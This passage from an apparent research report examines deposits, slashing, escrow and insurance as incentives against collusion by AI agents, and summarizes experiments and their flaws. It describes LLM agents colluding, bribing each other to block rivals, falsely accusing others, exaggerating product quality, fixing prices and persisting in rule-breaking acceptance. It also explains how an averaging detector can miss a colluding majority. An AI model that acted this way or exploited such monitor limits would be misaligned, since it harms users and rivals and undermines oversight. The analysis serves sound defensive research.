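The condition also suggests that stakes are most useful for agents that don't expect to keep operating. An agent with only a 50% chance of operating in the next period has a β of at most 0.5, so a larger stake deters it more unless capital costs more than 50% per period. In the example with the 70% theft and a capital cost of 3%, a stake of about 8% of the business is enough to deter an agent that plans to stay, but deterring one that plans to disappear takes about 66%. A system that can't tell the two apart has to require the larger stake from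 both.

Starting afresh with no reputation is a harsher punishment than keeping a damaged one. In simulations, fewer agents steal when they would lose their whole record than when they would keep part of it. A reputation system therefore has to record misconduct against an agent's old identity as well as deal with new identities. Otherwise, the agent can keep both the stolen money and its customers.

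One drawback of using the model to set a deposit against collusion is that it assumes an agent that steals always loses its stake (p = 1 and q = 0 in the earlier notation). If the adjudicator misses half of all cases, the stake would have to be much larger. The model also covers only one agent at a time. Its last result is a reason not to add too large a margin. Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake reduces effort because each extra customer is worth less to them.

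### Escrow, insurance and computing time

An agent without savings can put its pay at risk instead of a deposit. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, a client locks the payment for a job in a contract. The agent submits its work, and an evaluator releases the money or refunds the client. This escrow doesn't depend on identity, because the payment for each job serves as the security for that job.

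Its weakness is that the agent can lose only what the job pays. At the base-case error rates, a job would have to pay more than 208 to deter an agent from cheating for a gain of 100. Colluders can often gain far more than their pay, especially if one of the client's rivals is bribing them.

The insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues puts more money at risk. The firm pays claims from its own reserve rather than through an outside insurer, so the reserve works like a deposit that compensates the victim. In their example, a firm sets aside 1 ETH and promises 0.1 ETH for each breach, so the reserve covers ten claims. Later claimants must wait until the firm adds more.

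Other deposit schemes could copy how this one handles missing evidence. After each recorded action, software in the agent's harness sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far. If the user makes a claim, the firm must produce a matching log within three days, or the user wins. Lost or altered evidence therefore counts against the firm, which gives it a reason to stop its agents from tampering with the log.

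Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three standard sets of agent tasks. The first row of the table uses the records that agents already produce. For the second row, they changed the harness to record the user's permissions and the agent's important actions in a fixed format. The last two columns use the results as p and q, with a gain of 100 and the earlier capital cost of 1%.

| Records | Runs with a breach in which the checks found one | False positives | Smallest deposit that deters | Surplus an honest firm needs |
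|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 63.6% | 6.7% | 176 | 13.5 |
| Fixed format | 79.8% | 7.4% | 138 | 11.6 |

Better records help honest firms even though the false positive rate rises slightly, because a smaller deposit is enough. But these deposits are large enough only if users challenge every run. If users challenged only half, the smallest deposit in the second row would double to 276.

The results also apply only to rules that a program can check. Hua and colleagues exclude rules that require interpretation, such as a ban on sending money to "people I don't like". A ban on unfair deals with other agents would probably be excluded too.

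The full payout goes to the user, so a firm that expects many valid claims could pose as its own customer, stage ten breaches and file those claims first. This would empty the reserve into the firm's own accounts and leave real victims waiting. Burning part of each payout would make this expensive. Outsiders could also drain the reserve by tricking the agent into breaking its promise in ten separate sessions. Hua and colleagues accept that risk because they think an agent should keep to its rules even when a user tries to manipulate it.

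A compute bond replaces money with computing time. An agent needs computing time to run, so taking it away could stop an agent whose owner is out of reach. The disadvantage is that computing time can't be stored. An operator gets money back intact when a deposit ends, but a processor that stands idle for a month loses a month's work, which for the operator is like a capital cost of 100%.

The operator could post credits for future computing time instead, but their value falls as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing dropped by 40%, credits worth 208 would be worth 125, too little to deter cheating for the gain of 100 in the base case. The deposit therefore needs regular top-ups or a value fixed in money.

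### What agents have to post today

Live slashing mostly applies to computers that run blockchains and related services. The main standards for AI agents don't require a deposit.

| System | Status | What the operator can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum validators | Live | Up to the whole stake, at least 32 ETH to start |
| EigenLayer | Live, with slashing since April 2025 | A stake, under rules that each service writes |
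| x402 | Live since May 2025 | No deposit |
| ERC-8004 | Standard, proposed in August 2025 | Reputation, but no deposit |
| ERC-8183 | Draft standard, February 2026 | The pay for the job |
| Verifiable agent insurance | Working prototype, 2026 | A reserve |
| Comprehension-gated economy | Proposal, 2026 | A penalty under each contract |
| AgentBound Tokens | Proposal, 2025 | A token that nobody can sell |

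EigenLayer, from the company behind the EigenAI system discussed earlier, lets people pledge ETH to secure other services. Each service decides what counts as an offence, so a service for AI agents could in principle slash them for collusion if it had a way to prove that they colluded. Services can also redirect the money they slash instead of burning it, which brings back the problem of the common owner.

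ERC-8004 gives an agent a public identity, a place for customers to leave feedback, and a place for others to post proofs about its work. Anyone can register, and the standard doesn't tie an agent to a real person or firm. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's identity on the blockchain from its economic identity, and ERC-8004 provides only the first. A marketplace could add a deposit on top of the standard. x402 only moves money, letting software pay for data and services over the web.

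*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes capping the total penalties an agent could owe at any one time, with the cap based on how well the agent resists pressure and false information in tests. An agent that delegates work would be liable for the other agent's breaches. Any change to a model would cancel its certificate, so a developer couldn't alter 1% of the parameters and keep the old certificate. The scheme accepts only tasks whose results a program can check.

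It also claims to resist collusion, but in a narrow sense. The proof shows that a group of agents can't get access to riskier work by passing jobs among themselves, because the group's limit is that of its weakest member. The proof doesn't cover agents that honestly earn their certificates and then agree to fix a price.

Chaffer proposes giving each agent an AgentBound Token, which it couldn't transfer and would lose for misconduct. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) builds on this idea in a company's proposal for trading shares in assets such as property. In this design, an AI supervisor would look for collusion between agents and could slash their stakes through a smart contract.

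A token that nobody can sell ties up almost no capital, unlike a deposit. But losing it is a penalty only if the agent needs it to get work and can't easily obtain another, which makes it more like a licence. An operator that can register a new agent for free can replace a lost token that way.

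## What experiments with AI agents show

Few live systems take deposits from AI agents, so the evidence on how agents respond comes mostly from simulations. Liu and colleagues tested a complete deposit scheme with simulated workers, agents answering exam questions, and robot arms and a car. Other researchers have tested fines, slashing or escrow separately.

### Reporting in the main simulation

In the main simulation, ten agents shared a pool of 1,000 tasks over 1,000 time steps. Tasks came in five lengths, and each task paid 100. The honesty deposit and the reporting deposit were each 1,000, the pay for ten tasks. Two to five randomly chosen agents formed a colluding group. In some runs, its members monopolized tasks by deferring to one another and excluding outsiders. In others, one member held key positions to block outsiders. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the agents'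 decisions.

Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of the tasks. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of each set-up.

| Colluders | Monopoly, no report | Blocking, no report | Either kind, with a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 72.3% | 70.5–70.6% |

Blocking did the most damage when only two agents colluded. Larger groups completed enough tasks themselves to make up for the work they obstructed.

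A report brought completion back to its normal 70.5%, but Liu and colleagues had decided in advance who would report. One set of runs always had a single true reporter, and another added two false accusers. The runs therefore measure what reporting pays but don't test whether a model would choose to report. Any scheme that stopped the plan before it affected a task would also have returned completion to 70.5%.

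Liu and colleagues found that payoffs followed the intended order, with an agent that truthfully reported collusion earning more than any other. An honest agent earned about 7,000 from roughly 70 tasks. Under the scheme's rules, a reporter in a group of five gains 4,000 and each of its partners loses 1,000.

The agents probably had only a modest incentive to collude, though. A task took 14 steps on average, so an agent that finished 70 tasks was busy for about 985 of the 1,000 steps, and about 295 tasks were still unfinished at the end. Since the agents already had all the work they could handle, a colluder that did its own tasks could earn more only by picking quicker ones.

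The published deposit bound assumes that two colluders could take every task. If it is calculated using the simulation's 1,000 tasks and the full pay of 100 per task, the bound is 50,000. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, which they say "aligns with the security boundary discussed in our methodology". With 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 2,000 would meet the bound only if the profit on each task were 4 or less.

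A deposit of 2,000 may still be enough in this simulation, because no agent had time for anywhere near 500 tasks. But the deposit's success there doesn't support the bound, and it could be far too low in a system where colluders can be paid for work they skip.

### How models responded to the size of the deposit

Liu and colleagues also varied the honesty deposit and measured the share of agents that colluded at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model picks the most likely word each time. With no deposit and a temperature of 0, every agent colluded.

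| Temperature | Deposit that nearly or entirely ended collusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 for Gemini, 2,000 for DeepSeek |
| 0.5 | 2,500 for DeepSeek |
| 1 | 3,000 to 4,000 to cover all three models |

Honest operators could probably afford these deposits. With the wrongful forfeiture rate and capital cost used earlier (q = 0.02 and rT = 0.01), a deposit of 2,000 costs an honest operator 60, and one of 4,000 costs 120. The operator's income is about 7,000 before the costs of the work.

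However, the recommended deposit of 2,000 is too small for DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.5, where collusion fell below 5% only at 2,500. The main simulation used a deposit of 1,000. In another set of runs with the same deposit, 63% of DeepSeek agents colluded despite the reward and anonymity. Most of them apparently ignored the payoffs that were meant to make reporting the better choice.

DeepSeek needed twice as large a deposit as Gemini to stop colluding, although rational agents facing the same payoffs would all stop at the same deposit. A system open to many models would therefore have to set its deposit high enough to deter the least responsive one, and test again whenever an operator switched to a new model.

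In these runs, models that behaved more randomly needed larger deposits, but a large enough deposit brought even their collusion close to zero. This differs from the forum post discussed earlier, which suggested allowing for a fixed chance that an agent picks a bad action whatever the incentives. Deposits may do less to prevent slips such as misreading a rule, because these, unlike collusion, aren't deliberate.

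### Removing parts of the scheme

To see which parts of the scheme mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without anonymity, collusion among DeepSeek agents rose from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. Without the reward for reporting, collusion among ChatGPT agents rose from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500. Without an honesty deposit, all agents colluded, regardless of model.

The last result is hard to interpret because the reward is paid from the honesty deposits. Removing the deposits also removes the reward, so the test can't separate the effect of the possible loss from that of the reward.

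These tests also did not remove the reporting deposit by itself. Liu and colleagues argue that without it, agents would flood the system with false reports. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. In the main simulation, the agents that made false accusations were assigned to do so. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a reporting deposit makes a language model less likely to lie.

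When DeepSeek agents were offered no reward, collusion rose again once the deposit passed 3,000, and reached 53% at 4,000. A larger penalty would never lead an agent that rationally weighed its payoffs to collude more. Liu and colleagues take this result as proof that punishment alone can't sustain deterrence, but it could equally be a quirk of one model or an unpredictable effect of very large numbers in a prompt. Whatever the cause, a designer shouldn't assume that raising the deposit is always safe.

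### Perfect scores against other defences

Liu and colleagues also compared their scheme with GroupGuard and SentinelNet, two defences that detect and isolate misbehaving agents. Groups of five agents discussed questions from eight standard tests for up to three rounds. In the attacks, some members tried to steer the group towards wrong answers. Each score is the group's accuracy under attack as a percentage of its accuracy without one.

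Under one attack on a group running the model Qwen3-235B, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell to 43% of normal before GroupGuard raised it to 84%. SentinelNet's score fell as low as 68%, on a legal test, before recovering to 94%. The deposit scheme scored exactly 100% on all eight tests, for every model and attack.

Such uniform scores are unlikely to be measurements of groups under attack. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 questions, so one extra right or wrong answer would move a score by at least a point, and language models rarely give all the same answers when a test is repeated. More likely, the scheme scores 100% by assumption. If deposits deter every attacker, no attack takes place and the agents answer as usual. Liu and colleagues describe the result similarly, saying that their scheme prevents attacks from materializing.

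The comparison needed to show whether deposits would deter these attackers. The risk of losing a deposit may not change the behavior of an agent that a hacker controls or that somebody has told to give wrong answers. Liu and colleagues accept that their approach may be less effective against agents that are irrational or misbehave arbitrarily. The comparison also seems to combine results from different experiments, since the SentinelNet scores come from a model that isn't among the three listed for the test.

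### The robot trial and stated payoffs

The trial with two robot arms and a car tested the scheme on physical machines. Without the scheme, the left arm bribed the car to block the right one. Liu and colleagues report that all the models showed a strong aversion to collusion once the rules included deposits and rewards. Agents announced that they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report others. The announcements are weak evidence, because an agent planning to collude would have the same reason to make them. Liu and colleagues also do not report how many trials they ran, so the result is best read as a demonstration.

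None of the agents owned any money. The models read about the deposits in text. The contracts ran in Remix, a tool for writing and testing smart contracts, at an estimated cost of $0.30 each.

For human subjects, a hypothetical loss is a poor substitute for a real one. The difference may matter less for a language model, because a deployed model would also know about its operator's deposit only from text. But in deployment that text might be one line in a long set of instructions, mostly about making money, while in an experiment the model has few other things to consider.

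It is also unclear why the models comply. The prompt describes penalties for collusion and rewards for exposing it, so a model may infer that the writer wants no collusion and act accordingly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the size of the deposit also made a difference. ChatGPT agents still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 500, under the same rules as at higher deposits. A stronger test would keep the wording fixed and vary both the deposit and the gain from collusion. If models weigh payoffs, the deposit at which they stop colluding should rise with the gain, as the condition D_h > g/(p − q) predicts.

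### Collusion that outlives its reward

If agents collude only because it pays, they should stop when it no longer does. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's work. Each agent examined a short program for bugs, then accepted or rejected its partner's conclusion. A rule allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but the agents could exchange only two messages of 200 characters each, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule.

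Agents usually gained by accepting. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner was correct and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it was correct. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. After a pair's second collusive episode, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models.

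| Condition after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 for each unsupported acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
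| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never earned a reward didn't collude, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended and accepted anyway.

The fines were too small to show that penalties don't work. When both agents' conclusions are correct, mutual acceptance earns each agent 20 points and mutual rejection earns nothing. A fine of 10 cancels the 10 points an agent gets from its own acceptance, but the agent keeps the 10 it gets from its partner's, so each colluding agent is still 10 points ahead. A fine above 20 would have left colluding pairs worse off than honest ones, and a deposit scheme would have to take at least that much.

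Fining GPT-6-Luna without an explanation had no statistically reliable effect on collusion, while the same fine with an explanation reduced collusion in all 15 histories. A system that slashes deposits should therefore tell the agent which act it was fined for. Otherwise the model may not connect the smaller balance with what it did, although an operator may be able to investigate.

Replacing one member of a colluding pair didn't correct the other's behavior. With the reward stopped, the remaining colluder still accepted unsupported work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, though its new partner always refused. When Cahyono kept the reward and paired a colluder with a newcomer running another model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Expelling one slashed agent may therefore achieve little if its accomplices stay and collusion is still rewarded.

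Memory explains much of this persistence. Erasing all of it ended collusion in every history, but removing only the old messages, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. An operator that tops up a slashed deposit and puts the same agent back to work with its memory intact may soon lose the new deposit too. The system could require a memory reset before the agent returns, although that would also erase its useful experience.

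These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, because the fines came after collusion had become a habit, whereas an honesty deposit is in place from the start. If both findings hold, a penalty announced at registration should work better than the same penalty introduced later.

In a smaller test of reporting, Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and told them that the partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie, though the same agents had broken the rule by accepting unsupported work in 50 of 60 verdicts. Asking agents directly might therefore sometimes produce honest reports without a reward. However, these agents had nothing to lose by answering honestly, and colluders with their own deposits or collateral at stake might be less honest.

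The game is also an unusual case of collusion, because the agents couldn't both follow the rule and do their job. Cahyono says the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation. Without the message limit, the same agents read the full logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Before a system charges agents for breaking a rule, its designers should check that the agents are able to follow it.

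### Penalties in pricing markets

Price-setting games measure collusion more cleanly because economists can calculate the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used two competing sellers, both run by DeepSeek-V3.1, that could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each market lasted 300 periods. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.93. When the prompt stressed protecting profits, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when it pointed out that a lower price sells more.

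Garra then tried three remedies on both prompts. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only partway to the competitive level. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level and left no significant difference between the prompts. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices the most.

Unlike a fixed deposit, the successful penalty grew with the overcharge. It followed a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a cartel risks detection each period. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price the cartel eventually settles on, while damages that rise with the harm reduce it. The same may apply to deposits. A fixed forfeiture can deter agents from colluding, but those that collude anyway lose no more for charging the monopoly price than for charging slightly too much. Taking a share of the deposit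 that rises with the overcharge would give them a reason to charge less.

Riemer and colleagues had less success with fines in a similar market. They prompted a language model to act as a warden that watched the sellers and fined them. This generally reduced collusion only slightly, and with some prompts not at all. The fines were usually a few percent of profits.

The small size of the fines may explain the difference. Under the demand formula in Garra's market, two sellers earn about 51% more when both charge the monopoly price than when both charge the competitive price. A fine of a few percent would leave most of that gain. Riemer and colleagues mention a parallel study by Syrnikov and colleagues that found larger improvements in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. In both studies, though, profits stayed above the competitive level.

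Penalties work most predictably on programs that learn by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a penalty nearly eliminated collusion. That penalty was directly included in the number that each program learned to maximize. When a language model reads about a fine, there is no such direct link between the penalty and its behaviour.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested sellers run by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight could curb this, but sellers under urgent commercial pressure could keep coordinating prices even when they were being watched. An operator that posts a deposit and then orders its agent to raise profits quickly may therefore undo some of the deposit's effect.

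### Slashing robots that learn together

In *BE-CTDE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied slashing to simulated robots that learn to cross a grid without colliding. All eight robots shared one policy, a rule for choosing moves, which improved with their combined experience. Three or five of them sabotaged the others by blocking paths, occupying their destinations or moving back and forth. This also spoiled the training, because the policy learned from the saboteurs' behaviour.

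Each robot staked one token per episode. At intervals, software compared where each robot had moved with where the policy would have sent it, and flagged any robot whose total deviation was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A flagged robot lost its stake. The rest got theirs back, plus a reward of 0.1 tokens and, in some versions, a share of the forfeited stakes. A robot's remaining balance determined how much its experience counted in training, and a robot whose balance fell too low no longer contributed.

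Huang and colleagues derive a deterrence condition that adds this reward to the one used earlier. If every robot that isn't flagged receives b, honesty is the better choice when

g < (p − q)(D_h + b).

In the base case, with a gain of 100 and an error gap of 0.48, the deposit and reward together must exceed 208. Paying honest agents a reward of 50 each round would lower the required deposit to just over 158, but the system would have to fund that reward for every honest agent.

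The experiment doesn't test this condition, because the saboteurs followed fixed routines and couldn't respond to losing tokens. Slashing could help only by reducing their influence on training. The table shows the share of test runs in which every honest robot reached its destination, with obstacles on 30% of the grid.

| Robots in the test | Share that are saboteurs | No defence | Flags only | Flags and slashing |
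|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 0% | 90% | 94% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| 128 | 62.5% | 0% | 34% | 38% |

Slashing added four percentage points in each of these cases, and at most seven in any of the 24 conditions tested. The much larger jump from no defence to flags alone is puzzling, because the flags shouldn't have changed what the robots learned. In the flags-only version, the software recorded which robots misbehaved but still let them influence training as much as the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate every difference between the programs. Their records also don't show whether the results would hold if they trained the robots again.

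Redistributing the forfeited tokens worked better than burning them. At best, it cut collisions with obstacles from 20.4% to 11.6% of moves, in tests without the saboteurs that had been present during training. Burning protects a scheme against operators that report their own agents, but redistribution gave honest robots more influence over the shared policy in this experiment.

The detector has a weakness that would matter more for collusion, which Huang and colleagues exclude from their study. Because it compares each robot with the average, misbehaving robots raise the standard against which it judges them. With n robots and a threshold of k standard deviations, it can flag at most

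⌈n/(1 + k²)⌉ − 1

of them at once, where the brackets mean rounding up. For eight robots and a threshold of 1.5, the limit is two. If five of the eight are saboteurs, at least three keep their stakes each time and share in the money taken from the others. A colluding majority could profit from such a scheme. Once only three robots remain, the detector can't flag any.

### Sellers that back their claims with money

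Of the mechanisms tested in experiments, truth warrants are the closest to an ordinary deposit. A seller can put money in escrow behind a claim about its goods, and loses the money if a buyer proves the claim false. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sellers run by language models and 250 human buyers, over about 5,000 rounds of sales. The AI sellers exaggerated product quality when only buyers' ratings held them in check, and truth warrants limited the deception.

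In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human buyers and sellers with GPT-4o agents. Each seller secretly chose whether to make a high-quality or low-quality product, then decided what to advertise and whether to back the claim with a warrant, a deposit held in escrow. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They could then challenge a warranted claim for a fixed fee and collect the deposit if the claim was false. The study again found that sellers exploited a system based only on ratings, and that warrants reduced deception. Warrants still helped when messages put the sellers under financial pressure.

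The escrow works like an honesty deposit for a single sale. In a made-up example, a good product costs 4 more to make than a bad one, but a bad one advertised as good sells for the same price. If every buyer challenges a false claim, an escrow above 4 makes lying less profitable than selling the good product, but the escrow has to exceed 16 if only a quarter of buyers do. Buyers will challenge only when the escrow is worth more than the fee for challenging, so a very small escrow doesn't deter lying.

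Ratings alone are weakest when a seller is about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study that found a 44% rise in negative feedback on sellers before they left the site. With a warrant, a departing seller still stands to lose its escrow.

Warrants are easier to enforce than deposits against collusion, because the buyer receives the product and can see what is wrong with it. Lei and colleagues' simulation also assumes that checks are never wrong, so an honest seller does not risk losing its escrow. Neither study tested whether sellers would agree with each other to offer no warrants, which would leave buyers with only the ratings.

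Some claims are hard to check even after a sale. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026), who works for a company called Springbrand, studied AI merchants whose product claims the platform couldn't verify. The platform reduced a merchant's reputation and sales when complaints rose above the level that honest sellers normally attract. The penalty was larger for merchants with better reputations, because their claims receive less scrutiny. In Yu's tests, merchants using a companion method that reacts to such losses removed claims they couldn't support, and honest merchants lost nothing.

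That design needs no deposit from merchants and no ruling on each claim, but it relies on most complaints being genuine. A rival might push an honest merchant over the threshold by filing enough false complaints, unless each one put some of the rival's own money at risk.
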